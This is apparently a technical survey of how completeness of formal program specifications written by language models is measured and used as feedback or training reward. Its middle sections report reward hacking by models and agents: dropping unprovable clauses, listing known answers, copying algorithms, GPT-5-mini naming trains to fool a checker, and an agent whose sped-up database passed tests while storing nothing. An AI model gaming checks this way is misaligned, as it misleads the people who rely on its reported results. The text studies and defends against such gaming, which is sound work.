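Xie and colleagues judged that language models could not yet reliably prove that postconditions are equivalent. They built a tool, Post2Exe, that translates a postcondition into an ordinary Rust program, which they run on concrete outputs. The program must accept every correct output and reject every wrong one. If Post2Exe can't translate a postcondition, experts compare it with the reference.

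Each problem has an average of 246 right input-output pairs and 2,255 wrong ones. The wrong outputs come from three sources:

- A language model writes five versions of the program with plausible bugs, such as a wrong comparison or a forgotten special case.
- A standard tool makes small mutations to the code.
- A script changes right outputs directly, for instance by adding 1 to a number or reversing a list.

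The right outputs all come from the reference program. As in VerusEval, a postcondition that wrongly excludes other acceptable answers can therefore pass.

Each of the ten models had one attempt, with one example in the prompt and no feedback from Verus. The table shows six of them, scored on writing specifications and on writing code from the same descriptions:

| Model | Specifications | Code |
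|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.16% | 97.51% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.24% | 95.43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.66% | 53.08% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.56% | 94.14% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12.13% | 92.05% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0.40% | 82.50% |

Much of the gap between specifications and code comes from unfamiliar notation. Syntax errors account for 72% of GPT-5.5's failed specifications and nearly all of Qwen's. Among specifications without syntax errors, about 83% of GPT-5.5's passed, compared with about 42% of Claude Opus 4.7's, so GPT-5.5's lead was not just a matter of fewer syntax errors. In GPT-5.5's failed specifications, a wrong precondition alone was three times as common as a wrong postcondition alone, while in Opus's, wrong postconditions were about twice as common as wrong preconditions.

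One of Opus's answers shows why comparing a specification with a reference is useful. LeetCode problem 34 is to find the first and last positions of a target value in a sorted array, or return [−1, −1] if the value is absent. In a test where models had to write the specification, program and proof together, Opus wrote a correct binary search. Verus accepted the program, and it passed every test. But the postcondition required only that the result have two entries. Both of VeriContest's checks on specifications detected this weakness.

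### What newer models have scored

GPT-5.5, the best model in VeriContest's tests, dates from April 2026, and newer models have since done much better on proofs. GPT-5.5 wrote an acceptable proof for 13.8% of the problems when given the reference specification and the program. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) reports that agents running Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems for the 1,007 problems then in the benchmark. The agents used Lean instead of Verus and could revise their proofs repeatedly. The researchers also tested Opus 5.5 on the original Verus task, using the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, and it solved 49 with up to ten attempts at each.

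Serbanuta and colleagues report no new score for writing specifications from descriptions. They translated the existing references into a form that Lean could use. The 48.31% specification score they quote for GPT-5.5 comes from an earlier evaluation on 946 problems.

The 57.16% figure is therefore probably out of date, though it is hard to say by how much. Feedback from Verus would remove many of the syntax errors. But the Codex agent in Misu and colleagues' study used a newer model and had access to a verifier, yet produced adequate specifications for only 25% of its programs.

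### Incomplete specifications that reviewers had approved

Some of VeriContest's reference specifications were still incomplete after the experts' first review. Xie and colleagues ran Post2Exe on the 854 postconditions it could translate and found that 60 (7.0%) accepted a wrong output. Experts read the other 152 and found 13 more that were incomplete. The two reviewers had initially disagreed on 21 of those 152. The team corrected 132 of the 1,006 specifications, counting problems found at every stage.

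The original reference for LeetCode 34 was one of the 60. If the array is [5, 7, 7, 8, 8, 10] and the target is 8, the right answer is [3, 4]. The original postcondition also accepted [−9, −8]:

| Clause | Why [−9, −8] satisfies it |
|---|---|
| The result has two entries | It has two |
| If the target is absent, both entries are −1 | The target is present |
| If the first entry is −1, the target is absent | The first entry is −9 |
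| If the first entry is at least 0, it is the target's first position | The first entry is negative |
| If the second entry is at least 0, it is the target's last position | The second entry is negative |
| Both entries are −1, or neither is | Neither is |
| If the first entry is at least 0, it is no larger than the second | The first entry is negative |

The "if" clauses constrain only entries that are −1 or at least 0, so other negative numbers satisfy them vacuously, even though each clause looks reasonable and together they seem to cover both cases, target present and target absent. The repair requires each entry to be −1 or at least 0. Since the target is present, the first entry can't be −1, so the second can't be either. Both must be at least 0, and the clauses about positions then leave [3, 4] as the only possible output.

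Another reference specification had an "if" that should have been "if and only if". The task in LeetCode 1276 is to find how many burgers of each of two kinds use up all the tomato and cheese slices, or to return an empty list if this is impossible. The specification required a solution to exist if the result had two entries, but not the converse, so a program that always returned the empty list would satisfy it.

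In CLEVER, 48 of the 80 faulty references contain mistakes in how the author expressed a condition in Lean. The most common, in 15 problems, is an "and" where the author needed an "if". For example, "n is positive and the result has n elements" is false for every result when n = 0, so no program can satisfy the specification. The correct form is "if n is positive, the result has n elements". Missing brackets caused another 12 faults. Lean reads `A ∧ B → C` as `(A ∧ B) → C`, so if the author meant `A ∧ (B → C)`, the formula no longer requires A. In 21 problems, the author misinterpreted the description.

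Proving programs against these references was a poor way to find the faults, since Claude proved a program correct for 34 of the 81 problems with a faulty reference or helper. Comparing the reference with an independently generated specification revealed far more. Sosso and colleagues checked how consistent these findings were and found that GPT-5.4 or Kimi had also attributed a fault to the reference in 77 of the 81 problems. This suggests that even when an expert has already written a specification, it is useful to have a model generate a second one from the same description and to look at where the two disagree.

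### Property-based testing of published specifications

Property-based testing takes less effort and needs no second specification. It generates many cases automatically and looks for one that violates a stated property. Programmers normally use it on code, but Feng (2026), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, describes using it on specifications. For an input i with the intended output o, the tests check that the precondition admits i, that the postcondition accepts o, and that the postcondition rejects every other output. Spec-Harness also checks the first two properties.

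Proving the last property in Lean was slow. According to Feng, a budget that would cover dozens of similar proofs in Dafny covered only three or four in Lean. Testing can't prove the property but can refute it by finding a single wrong output that the specification accepts.

Feng's team ran these tests on 292 published, human-written specifications, 188 from VERINA and 104 from CLEVER. The tests flagged 13 in VERINA and 18 in CLEVER as too weak, about 10% of the total. The VERINA team has fixed nearly all of theirs, and the CLEVER team acknowledged all 18. The true share of faulty specifications is probably higher, since the later audit found faults in half of CLEVER's references. That audit also covered problems that the tests left out, and it looked for misread descriptions as well as weak specifications.

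One of the VERINA specifications has the same gap as LeetCode 34. The task is to return the last position of an element in a sorted array, or −1 if it is absent. The postcondition only constrains results of at least −1, so it accepts −2 for any array. It also accepts position 0 when the array is empty and the element is 0, because the kind of Lean array access it uses returns a default value past the end of the array, which is 0 for integers. Requiring the result to be at least −1 and less than the array's length fixes both problems.

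A CLEVER specification for writing a number in binary, with "db" before and after it, has a subtler fault. For the number 0, it accepts "db/db" as well as "db0db". It converts each character in the middle to a digit by subtracting the character code of "0". The code for "/" is one lower, but subtraction on Lean's natural numbers never goes below 0, so "/" also counts as the digit 0. Random strings would almost never begin and end with "db", so the tool makes small changes to the intended output instead, such as replacing one character.

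The third property assumes that each input has only one right output. Feng gives a counterexample from quicksort, which partitions a list into parts whose internal order doesn't matter. A complete specification of partitioning would fail the test. Feng suggests letting the user define which outputs are equivalent, and requiring all accepted outputs to be equivalent. Testing also can't detect a specification that just restates a particular algorithm.

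### Model-written and human-written test assertions

A model's work can also be compared with an expert's by how many faults each catches. Molinelli and colleagues did this for test assertions, which are simpler than postconditions because each applies to only one test input. They took tests from four of their Java projects and measured the share of mutants the tests killed with different assertions. The model was Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters.

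| Project | No assertions | Model's assertions | Developers' assertions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| twilio-java | 3% | 15% | 25% | 25% |
| liqp | 7% | 38% | 42% | 42% |
| nfe | 45% | 79% | 61% | 80% |
| ladybug | 19% | 41% | 52% | 52% |
| Average | 19% | 43% | 45% | 50% |

The model did worse than the developers in three of the four projects but much better in nfe, so its average was close to theirs (43% against 45%). Adding the model's assertions to the developers' killed more mutants only in nfe.

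The model's scores also leave out its failures. It wrote 79 assertions, of which 32 did not compile and 8 failed on the original program. The researchers confirmed that those 8 were wrong and the other 39 were right, and they counted only the 39 towards the score. A developer using the model would have had to discard or repair about half of its assertions. The model dates from 2024, so current ones would probably produce fewer unusable assertions.

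The developers' assertions missed more than half of the mutants, so matching those assertions would not show that a set of assertions is complete. The model's assertions were often weaker than the developers' but still correct. Where a developer had written out the exact string a method should return, the model's assertion tended to check something already in the test, such as the number of attributes in an XML element.

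## Using a completeness score as feedback or as a training reward

An agent can also use a completeness score as feedback, revising its draft specification until the score rises, or developers can use the score as a reward to train a model to write specifications. In both cases, whatever the score fails to measure matters more, because the specifications are being optimized to raise the score.

### Why verifier acceptance favours weak specifications

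If a program satisfies a postcondition, it also satisfies every weaker one, and weaker ones are usually easier to prove. A model rewarded only when the verifier accepts its output can therefore increase its reward by deleting a clause that the verifier can't prove. Adding a clause doesn't increase the reward unless the proof of another function depends on that clause.

*Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to add specifications to Dafny programs. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The first reward depended only on whether the result compiled and verified. The share of verified specifications rose, but the share at least as strong as a reference kept falling, because the model left out clauses that Dafny could not verify. Adding a reward for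 specifications that were provably as strong as the reference stopped the fall, though slightly fewer specifications verified. This reward requires a reference for every training program, and in *Re:Form* a language model had written the references.

Misu and colleagues optimised the prompt instead of the model. Their optimiser, GEPA, tries a prompt, has a language model diagnose the failures, and proposes a new version. A specification scored 1 if it verified, 0.3 if it had a single verification error, 0.1 if it had several and 0 if it had a syntax error. Deleting the only failing clause would thus raise the score from 0.3 to 1. GPT-4o wrote the specifications and diagnosed the failures. The table shows the share of programs verified before and after optimisation:

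| Starting prompt | SpecGen's benchmark | FormalBench |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 39.8% → 46.6% | 17.8% → 18.6% |
| Examples with step-by-step reasoning | 46.6% → 44.1% | 19.2% → 19.8% |
| Examples that split the task into smaller steps | 45.8%, unchanged | 20.0%, unchanged |

Optimisation helped the plain prompt most, but no optimised prompt beat the best hand-written one on either benchmark. For the third prompt, GEPA found no version that did better in validation, so it kept the original. A newer model might find better prompts. The experiment measured only verification, so it doesn't show whether the contracts became weaker.

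### Giving the scores to coding agents

Misu and colleagues then gave agents the four Spec-Harness scores, which separately measure the correctness and completeness of preconditions and postconditions. They tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Codex and their own agent, VeriAct, both using gpt-6.1-sol. Each agent attempted 120 programs from each benchmark, once with only the verifier and once with the scores as well, and had ten tool calls per program each time.

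The agents saw the scores but not the test cases behind them. The final evaluation used different test cases and counted a specification as adequate if it verified and reached at least 0.75 for both correctness and completeness of the postcondition. The table shows the results without and with the scores:

| Agent | Benchmark | Adequate | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | SpecGen's | 60% → 75% | 88% → 88% |
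| Codex | FormalBench | 25% → 41% | 74% → 69% |
| Claude Code | SpecGen's | 52% → 62% | 86% → 74% |
| Claude Code | FormalBench | 23% → 28% | 68% → 45% |
| VeriAct | SpecGen's | 57% → 63% | 90% → 88% |
| VeriAct | FormalBench | 25% → 28% | 87% → 68% |

The gains were statistically significant for Codex on both benchmarks and for Claude Code on SpecGen's. The other three gains could be due to chance, especially since each agent ran only once per program in each condition.

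The loss in verification is partly due to the limit on tool calls. A stronger postcondition is harder to prove, and in 37 tasks Claude Code submitted a specification that met the target scores but did not verify. With a higher limit, some of these might have verified. The specifications that did verify were much better. On FormalBench, the share of Claude Code's verified specifications that were adequate rose from 34% to 61%. Each task took 1.4 to 2.2 times as long with the scores.

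Codex also improved its preconditions, although its instructions set no target for them. On SpecGen's benchmark, the preconditions admitted at least three quarters of the valid inputs for 84% of programs, up from 72%.

### Filtering training data

*Automated Proof Generation for Rust Code via Self-Evolution* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2024) made earlier use of such scores to choose training data. Its system, SAFE, trains models to write proofs for Verus. This training requires thousands of specifications, so SAFE generates them with language models and scores them with Lahiri's method of testing correct and altered outputs. It keeps specifications that accept at least 80% of the correct outputs and reject at least 60% of the altered ones.

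Both thresholds are deliberately below 100%. GPT-4o wrote some of the test cases, so a correct specification may fail a test because the test is wrong. Incomplete specifications are also useful for practice early in training, when complete ones are often too hard to prove. Very weak specifications are not useful, because Verus can prove them without help from the model.

SAFE kept 19,017 specifications, and its final model proved 43% of 139 human-written benchmark tasks on the first attempt. Replacing the filtered specifications with unfiltered ones in the last round of training data lowered this to 30%. A model trained only on that round's unfiltered data reached 17%, but it also had less training data, so the drop to 30% is the better estimate of the filter's effect. These figures measure skill at writing proofs. A threshold of 60% would be too low for deciding whether to rely on a specification.

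### How SpecRL turns rejected outputs into a reward

SpecRL, by Huang and colleagues, uses the completeness score itself as a training reward. Before training, it builds a set of wrong-output tests for each Dafny program:

1. It selects one method and turns its existing contract into a function that returns true or false for a given input and output.
2. A language model proposes about five inputs, and SpecRL runs the method to get the real outputs.
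3. The language model proposes about three wrong outputs for each input, aimed at mistakes that a weak contract might permit.
4. SpecRL runs the existing contract on these tests. A second language model then looks for wrong behaviour that the tests miss, and SpecRL adds tests for it.

This produced 58,256 tests for 5,002 programs and cost about $250. Because the method is deterministic, the code cannot produce any of the altered outputs, though a user might still find one acceptable.

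During training, the model sees a program without its annotations and writes eight versions of them. Each version earns 0.05 if it contains a readable Dafny file, another 0.15 if the file compiles, and another 0.30 if it verifies. A version that passes all three stages also earns up to 0.50 for the wrong outputs it rejects:

reward = 0.50 + 0.50 × (wrong outputs rejected / wrong outputs tested)

One example is a program that returns the maximum of an array, or −1 if the array is empty. Contract A requires a non-empty array and a result at least as large as every element. Contract B accepts any array, keeps A's condition on the result, and also requires the result to be an element if the array is not empty.

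| Input | Real output | Wrong output | Contract A | Contract B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14, the sum | permits | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 | permits | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| [] | −1 | 99 | permits | permits |

Both contracts verify, so without the last stage each would earn 0.50. With it, A earns 0.625 and B earns 0.875. This difference matters because the training algorithm compares each version with the others for the same program:

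advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes versions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the reward depends only on verification and all eight versions verify, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. With the last stage included, the model learns to produce specifications like B more often than ones like A, and it can still increase its reward by specifying what happens for an empty array.

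SpecRL gives no reward for changing the code, using `assume`, or writing trivial clauses such as `ensures true`. Without the rule against trivial clauses, a trivial contract that verifies would earn 0.50, while a serious attempt that compiles but fails verification would earn 0.20.

### What SpecRL's training changed

Huang and colleagues tested the trained models on 232 longer programs that they had not used for training. They compared SpecRL with the same model before reinforcement learning, and with a version trained on a reward like Yan and colleagues', which depends on matching or exceeding a reference. For the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, the averages for a single attempt were:

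| | Before | Reference-based reward | SpecRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 5.4% | 7.8% | 10.4% |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 18.2% | 17.6% | 24.3% |
| Provably at least as strong as the reference | 2.9% | 3.0% | 5.9% |

The second row must include contracts that failed verification, because otherwise its average could not exceed the share that verified. The third row is the more independent check, since it doesn't use the wrong-output tests. Its figure doubled, but the share of contracts that verified nearly doubled too. If only verified contracts count in the third row, about 54% of them were as strong as the reference before training, compared with about 56% after training with SpecRL and 39% with the reference-based reward. SpecRL therefore seems to have produced more verified contracts without making the typical one weaker or much stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute the higher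 verification rate to stronger contracts for called functions, which make their callers easier to verify.

A reference can also stop the improvement too early. One method in the study searches a list for an item with a given name. The reference contract required only that a matching item exist if the method returned true, so it permitted false even when the item was present, and it rejected 2 of 8 wrong outputs. The model trained with references added a condition for the first item only, which was enough for full reward, and its contract rejected 5. SpecRL's model wrote a contract that required true if and only if any item in the list matched, and this rejected all 8.

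### How a contract can gain score without gaining meaning

The simplest way to game a completeness score is to write a specification that rejects nearly everything, such as the postcondition `false`. When Huang and colleagues removed the verification stage from the reward for their 1.5-billion-parameter model, its contracts rejected 29% of wrong outputs instead of 22%, but fewer of the contracts verified than before reinforcement learning.

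A contract can also list the answers to known inputs:

```
ensures a == [5, 3, 7] ==> m == 7
ensures a == [2, 9] ==> m == 9
```

For a program that returns the maximum, both clauses are true. They reject every wrong output for these two lists and allow any output for every other list. Daikon's contract for the absolute value had the same fault, although Daikon wasn't optimising a score.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models did something similar in logic puzzles. The models had to find a rule for which trains go east, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". Some answers instead listed the eastbound trains by name, and a checker that only compared the labels accepted these answers. GPT-5-mini did this 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 times at medium and 84 times at high. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which were not trained with the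 same kind of reinforcement learning, never did. The study shows that the incentive exists, but it did not cover program contracts, so it does not show how often the problem would occur there.

A third trick is to copy the program's algorithm into the postcondition. Such a contract can reject every output that the code doesn't produce, but it doesn't check the code independently. *AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, November 2026) trained models to write Lean specifications from descriptions and used language models to detect copied algorithms. A specification that restated the algorithm earned a reward of 0.1, less than the 0.2 for one that failed its tests. The researchers found that a reward of 0.3 for restatement would have encouraged it on problems where no attempt fully succeeded.

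If timeouts or broken loop invariants count as kills, a model could also raise its mutation score without changing the contract, by writing annotations that make proofs slow or fragile.

### Testing the defences

The table shows which checks expose each kind of contract:

| Contract | New inputs | Right outputs | New wrong outputs for the same inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | no | yes | no |
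| Lists the answers to known inputs | yes | no | no |
| Permits any of the three results a function can return | no | no | yes, if they include results for other inputs |
| Copies a faulty program | no | only if they come from another source | no |

A separate correctness score is essential for catching contracts that reject too much, and the verification stage does this in SpecRL. A correctness score does not catch contracts that list known answers, because they accept every correct output.

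Held-out tests expose such lists if they use new inputs, and they are most convincing when someone else made them. Wang and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter model improved from 57% to 92% on VERINA, which is scored with expert references and test cases that the model hadn't seen. In the agent experiment, by contrast, the held-out tests altered outputs by the same rules as the feedback tests, so a contract that permits any of a function's three possible results could score well on both.

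Scores on held-out tasks can be misleading if those tasks share a flaw with the training tasks. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a model to write Dafny code for given contracts, and its average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.02 to 0.58. But some contracts were so weak that a constant answer satisfied them, and some prompts included a helper function that already computed the answer. After Tan filtered out such tasks, the held-out reward peaked at 0.25. The filter also removed easy tasks, so exploitation of these flaws doesn't explain the whole difference.

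**Fresh mutants** are a weaker defence than changing the inputs, because the list of known answers still kills every mutant that gets a listed input wrong. For example, it kills the mutant that replaces `>` with `<` in the maximum program, which returns 3 for [5, 3, 7]. Helff and colleagues tested a defence comparable to changing the inputs by renaming the trains before checking a rule, which makes a list of names useless. They trained one copy of a model with the original checker and another with the renaming checker. The gap between the scores on original and renamed puzzles grew during training for the first copy and stayed near zero for the second.

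None of these checks is enough if the tests and the contract share the same mistake. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a theoretical study of training with an imperfect checker, concludes that controlling such exploitation requires information about correctness from outside the checker, such as human audits of some answers. Wang and colleagues manually audited 100 specifications that had passed their tests and language-model judges. Ten were wrong, all because of how they defined valid inputs, so preconditions are a sensible place to start when auditing high-scoring specifications.

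## Finding requirements that no completeness score detects

A specification can omit a requirement and still get a perfect completeness score if the code, tests or reference that stand in for the user's intent also omit it.

Take the bank whose programmer forgot the daily withdrawal limit, and suppose the limit should be 500. When a customer with a balance of 1,000 asks for 700, the code pays out and returns a new balance of 300. A tool that takes its right outputs from the code will record 300 as right, and might alter it to get 299 and 301 as wrong outputs. Two possible contracts do as follows:

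| Contract | Accepts 300 | Rejects 299 and 301 | Code verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new balance is the old balance minus the amount | yes | yes | yes |
| The same, but a request above the daily limit leaves the balance unchanged | no | yes | no |

The second contract is the one the bank wants, yet it looks worse.

Let R again be the set of input-output pairs that the user would accept, and let T be the set that the stand-in accepts. If the stand-in lacks a requirement, T contains pairs that are not in R. The completeness score takes its wrong outputs from outside T, so it never tests whether the specification rejects the pairs in T that are not in R. Once a specification rejects everything outside T, adding the missing requirement can't raise its completeness score but can lower its correctness score. Similarly, 11 contracts in VerusEval failed a comparison because they included a requirement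 that the reference lacked.

### A database that stored nothing

In *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, Lorica (2026) retells an example from a conference talk by the computer scientist Ion Stoica. The example involves a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name (`put`) and returns it on request (`get`). A coding agent made the store about six times as fast, and the new version passed its tests but no longer stored anything. The values in the test data followed a pattern, so the program calculated the expected value for each `get` in the benchmark.

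*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), by Stoica and colleagues, distinguishes two causes of such failures. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and the requirements they state, and the model gap is the difference between the conditions assumed during checking and those in the real world. The database had both gaps, because nobody had written down that it must store whatever users supply, and the benchmark assumed predictable values.

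A formal contract could have prevented this shortcut. If `get` must return the value most recently saved under a name, a verifier has to consider every possible value, so calculating the expected ones no longer works. But a database that keeps everything in memory also satisfies this contract, even though it loses all its data when the machine crashes. The paper gives the same gap as its example of an omission, because "put and get values" leaves out survival across a crash. Altering the results of `get` can't expose the gap unless some test includes a crash.

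### Kinds of omission

The withdrawal limit is specific to one bank, but other omissions recur in many kinds of programs, often because a contract about inputs and results has no obvious place for the missing requirement.

One kind concerns effects on other state. This Dafny contract is for a method that writes a value at one position of an array:

```
method Set(a: array<int>, i: int, v: int)
  requires 0 <= i < a.Length
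  modifies a
  ensures a[i] == v
```

The `modifies` line lets the method change the array, and nothing requires the other elements to stay the same, so the method may replace them all with zeros. The contract needs another clause stating that every other element equals its old value. This is one of the omissions that Spec-Harness doesn't test for.

It is also easy to forget to specify what must hold when a method throws an exception. In the Java specification language JML, an `ensures` clause applies only when a method returns normally, and a separate `signals` clause covers exceptions. Suppose a method transfers money by subtracting it from one account and then adding it to another. If the second account is closed, the method may throw an exception after the subtraction, and the money disappears without violating the `ensures` clause. A tool that treats every exception as a sign of invalid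 input can't detect this.

Contracts rarely limit how much time or memory a program uses. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. Coding agents repeatedly rewrote the program to make it faster, and the proof had to pass after each change. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 for a Rust program, but it used more memory. The proved property doesn't limit memory use or even require compression, since a program that returns every file unchanged satisfies it.

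Secrecy is harder to express because it involves comparing several runs. A password check that stops at the first wrong character returns the right answer every time, but an attacker who measures how long it takes can learn how many characters were right. For a guess g and any two stored passwords s₁ and s₂ of the same length, the missing requirement is:

time(g, s₁) = time(g, s₂)

No single run can violate this secrecy requirement, so no test of one input and one output can detect that it is missing. Specifications can include secrecy if someone asks for it. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved several security properties for the code behind the messaging app Signal, including forward secrecy, which means that stealing a user's keys today doesn't reveal yesterday's messages.

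Assumptions about the environment can hide further omissions. A proof about a queue may assume that the program can always get more memory. If memory runs out, the queue might drop an item, a case the proof doesn't cover. Such assumptions also go out of date as hardware, other software and operating procedures change.

The last kind of missing requirement concerns how functions interact, and it can be missing even when each function's contract is complete. Suppose `applyCoupon` reduces the price of an order by 20%, as its contract requires. Calling it twice reduces a price of 100 to 64. If the shop allows only one coupon per order, that requirement concerns the order's whole history, so it has to go into an invariant or a temporal property. Scoring the contract of `applyCoupon` on its own won't reveal that the requirement is missing.

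### Choosing a property that can be stated mechanically

One response is to prove only a property that nearly every user wants and that a tool can state without knowing the program's purpose. Anthropic and the startup Theorem did this in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

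The libraries were already part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs software on huge numbers of generated inputs to look for crashes. Each test has an entry point, a short program that passes the input to the library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proof project took the expected outcome of these tests and required it for every input under 64 MB. The program must exit normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Claude proved this for 239 entry points, and the proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs.

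The Russian news site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the earlier tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat.

The property is still incomplete by design. An image library that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy it, unless a developer had written an assertion that the blank picture violates. The proofs also assume a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and a particular description of how Linux behaves. They don't cover other functions in the same libraries or bugs that require two threads. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they proved. Anthropic did this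 here and also stated its assumptions.

A property of this kind has a known gap, which is easier to deal with than an unknown one, but the gap is large. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs as violations of a program's implicit rules, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, forgetting a withdrawal limit doesn't make a program crash.

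### Can a language model notice what is missing?

Results from Verus-SpecGym suggest caution in using another language model to find omissions, although it is the obvious candidate because it can read a specification in seconds. In this environment, Agarwal and colleagues tested model-written specifications for programming contests. The models had the full problem statement, could run Verus, and could try their drafts on sample cases before the hidden tests, but some specifications still left out important assumptions about the input.

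The researchers illustrate this with a search in a sorted array. One precondition checks only the array's length, so it admits [3, 2, 3], which isn't sorted. Another is too strict. It requires each element to be larger than the one before, which excludes the valid input [10, 20, 20, 20, 30].

The language model that judged these specifications missed 26% of the failures, even though the problem statement contained the requirements. A judge will probably do worse when nobody has written the requirement down.

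*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines why absences are hard to find. The researchers gave models a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and a list of 15 words. In one task the models judged the words one at a time, and in the other they listed all the words that fit. Both tasks used F1, a score that is 1 for a perfect answer and falls with wrong inclusions and omissions. From the smallest to the largest model in one family, F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing.

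When models reviewed answer lists with planted errors, they detected wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. A reviewer can reject "stone" from a list of double-letter words by checking that word alone, but has to go back through all the candidates to notice that "coffee" is missing. The same pattern appeared in 43,227 scored items from a real deployment, where omissions outnumbered wrong inclusions in the answer keys by ten to one, although that count relies on a model's judgement.

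Applying this to specifications takes some care, because an answer missing from a list makes the standard too strict, while a missing requirement makes it too loose. When the models wrote test suites for code, they invented requirements, and their suites accepted only 19 to 42% of the correct solutions. Missing requirements are probably also hard to spot in review, and should be harder to spot than missing answers because there is no list of 15 candidates to go back to.

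Most of these results come from fairly small models that answered without extended reasoning. On a task with a simple rule, reasoning cut GPT-5.1's gap between judging and listing from 0.26 to 0.01. Reasoning didn't help GPT-5.1 write test suites, where no simple rule was available, and it helped Claude Opus only partly. Finding missing requirements is more like writing test suites.

### Examples that separate two specifications

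Judging an example is easier than listing requirements, so reviewers should be shown concrete behaviour instead of being asked to approve a specification. A solver can look for a case on which two candidate specifications disagree, as it does when comparing a specification with a reference. For the bank's two contracts, the reviewer could be asked: "A customer with 1,000 in the account asks for 700 in one day. Should the bank pay?"

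The reviewer needs to know what the bank wants, or who to ask, but doesn't need to read logic or match the model's knowledge of verification. For a secrecy requirement, the example has to show two runs, such as two wrong passwords that take different times to reject. The reviewer may need someone to explain why an attacker would care about the difference.

The method fails when both candidates omit the same requirement, because the solver then finds no difference to ask a reviewer about. Someone can create a difference by adding a possible requirement to a copy of the specification, then ask the reviewer whether the behaviour that requirement forbids would matter. These examples also often lie close to the boundary of what is acceptable, where Chen and colleagues found that even experts' judgements became unstable. Reviewers should therefore be able to answer "I don't know", and that answer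 is a reason to ask someone else.

Examples with known answers also help. Chen and colleagues discarded every model-written test suite that rejected a solution known to be right. Only 5 to 39% of the suites survived, but these rejected at most about 5% of correct solutions, compared with 58 to 92% before filtering. This removes invented requirements but can't reveal missing ones. To find those, a team could collect behaviours it already knows are unacceptable, for example from past incidents and complaints, and check whether the specification permits any of them. This check draws on the reviewer's experience, which the model may lack.

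### Independent authors and independent sources

A second specification is also a good way to find faults in the first, as the audit of CLEVER's references showed. But it doesn't reveal requirements that both specifications omit. Lorica warns that another agent reviewing the same incomplete requirements may miss the same thing. If both agents read only the bank's code, neither has a reason to expect a withdrawal limit.

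Giving the second author a different source therefore matters more. *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how Microsoft derives the specification for its cryptographic library SymCrypt from a published standard, derives a separate model from the Rust code, and proves that the two agree. Because the specification comes from the standard, a mistake in the code can't get into it. But the standard may also have gaps. A standard for a file format, for instance, usually doesn't limit how long a program may take to read a file.

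Most business software has no published standard, so missing requirements have to come from people. *Mind the Intent Gap* (2026) points out that when one person describes a task to an agent, the colleagues who used to join such discussions are left out. It proposes that people from several disciplines agree on the intent before the agent builds anything, and that a knowledge base record the decisions made in each change. This takes a lot of people's time, but each person only needs to know their own part.

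Two independent reviewers can also estimate how many omissions remain, with a method that ecologists use to count animals. If one reviewer finds 8 missing requirements, the other finds 6, and 4 are on both lists, the estimated total is:

8 × 6 / 4 = 12

Together the two reviewers have found 10 requirements, so about 2 are left. The estimate assumes that a requirement found by one reviewer is no more likely to be found by the other. Two copies of the same model violate this assumption badly. If both find the same 8 requirements, the formula gives a total of 8, which leaves out any requirements that neither copy can find.

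### Checklists and expert review

A checklist turns the search for an absence into a series of questions. The recurring kinds of omission suggest these:

| Kind of omission | Question | Who may know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on other state | What must stay the same when this runs? | Whoever maintains the data |
| Exceptional exits | If it stops halfway, what must still be true? | Support staff |
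| Time and memory | How slow or large would make it useless? | Users and operators |
| Secrecy | Who must not learn what, even from timing? | A security engineer |
| Environment | What if the machine crashes or memory runs out? | Operators |
| Interactions | What may happen twice, at once or in the wrong order? | Whoever sets the business rules |

A reviewer who can't read the specification can answer some of these questions and pass the others on. More technical questions need a specialist. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, list questions to settle about a queue shared by several threads before starting a proof. These questions include which operations are atomic, meaning that no other thread can see them half done, and whether a callback (a function that the queue calls) may itself call the queue. A model's specification may rely on the unstated assumption that callbacks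 never do this.

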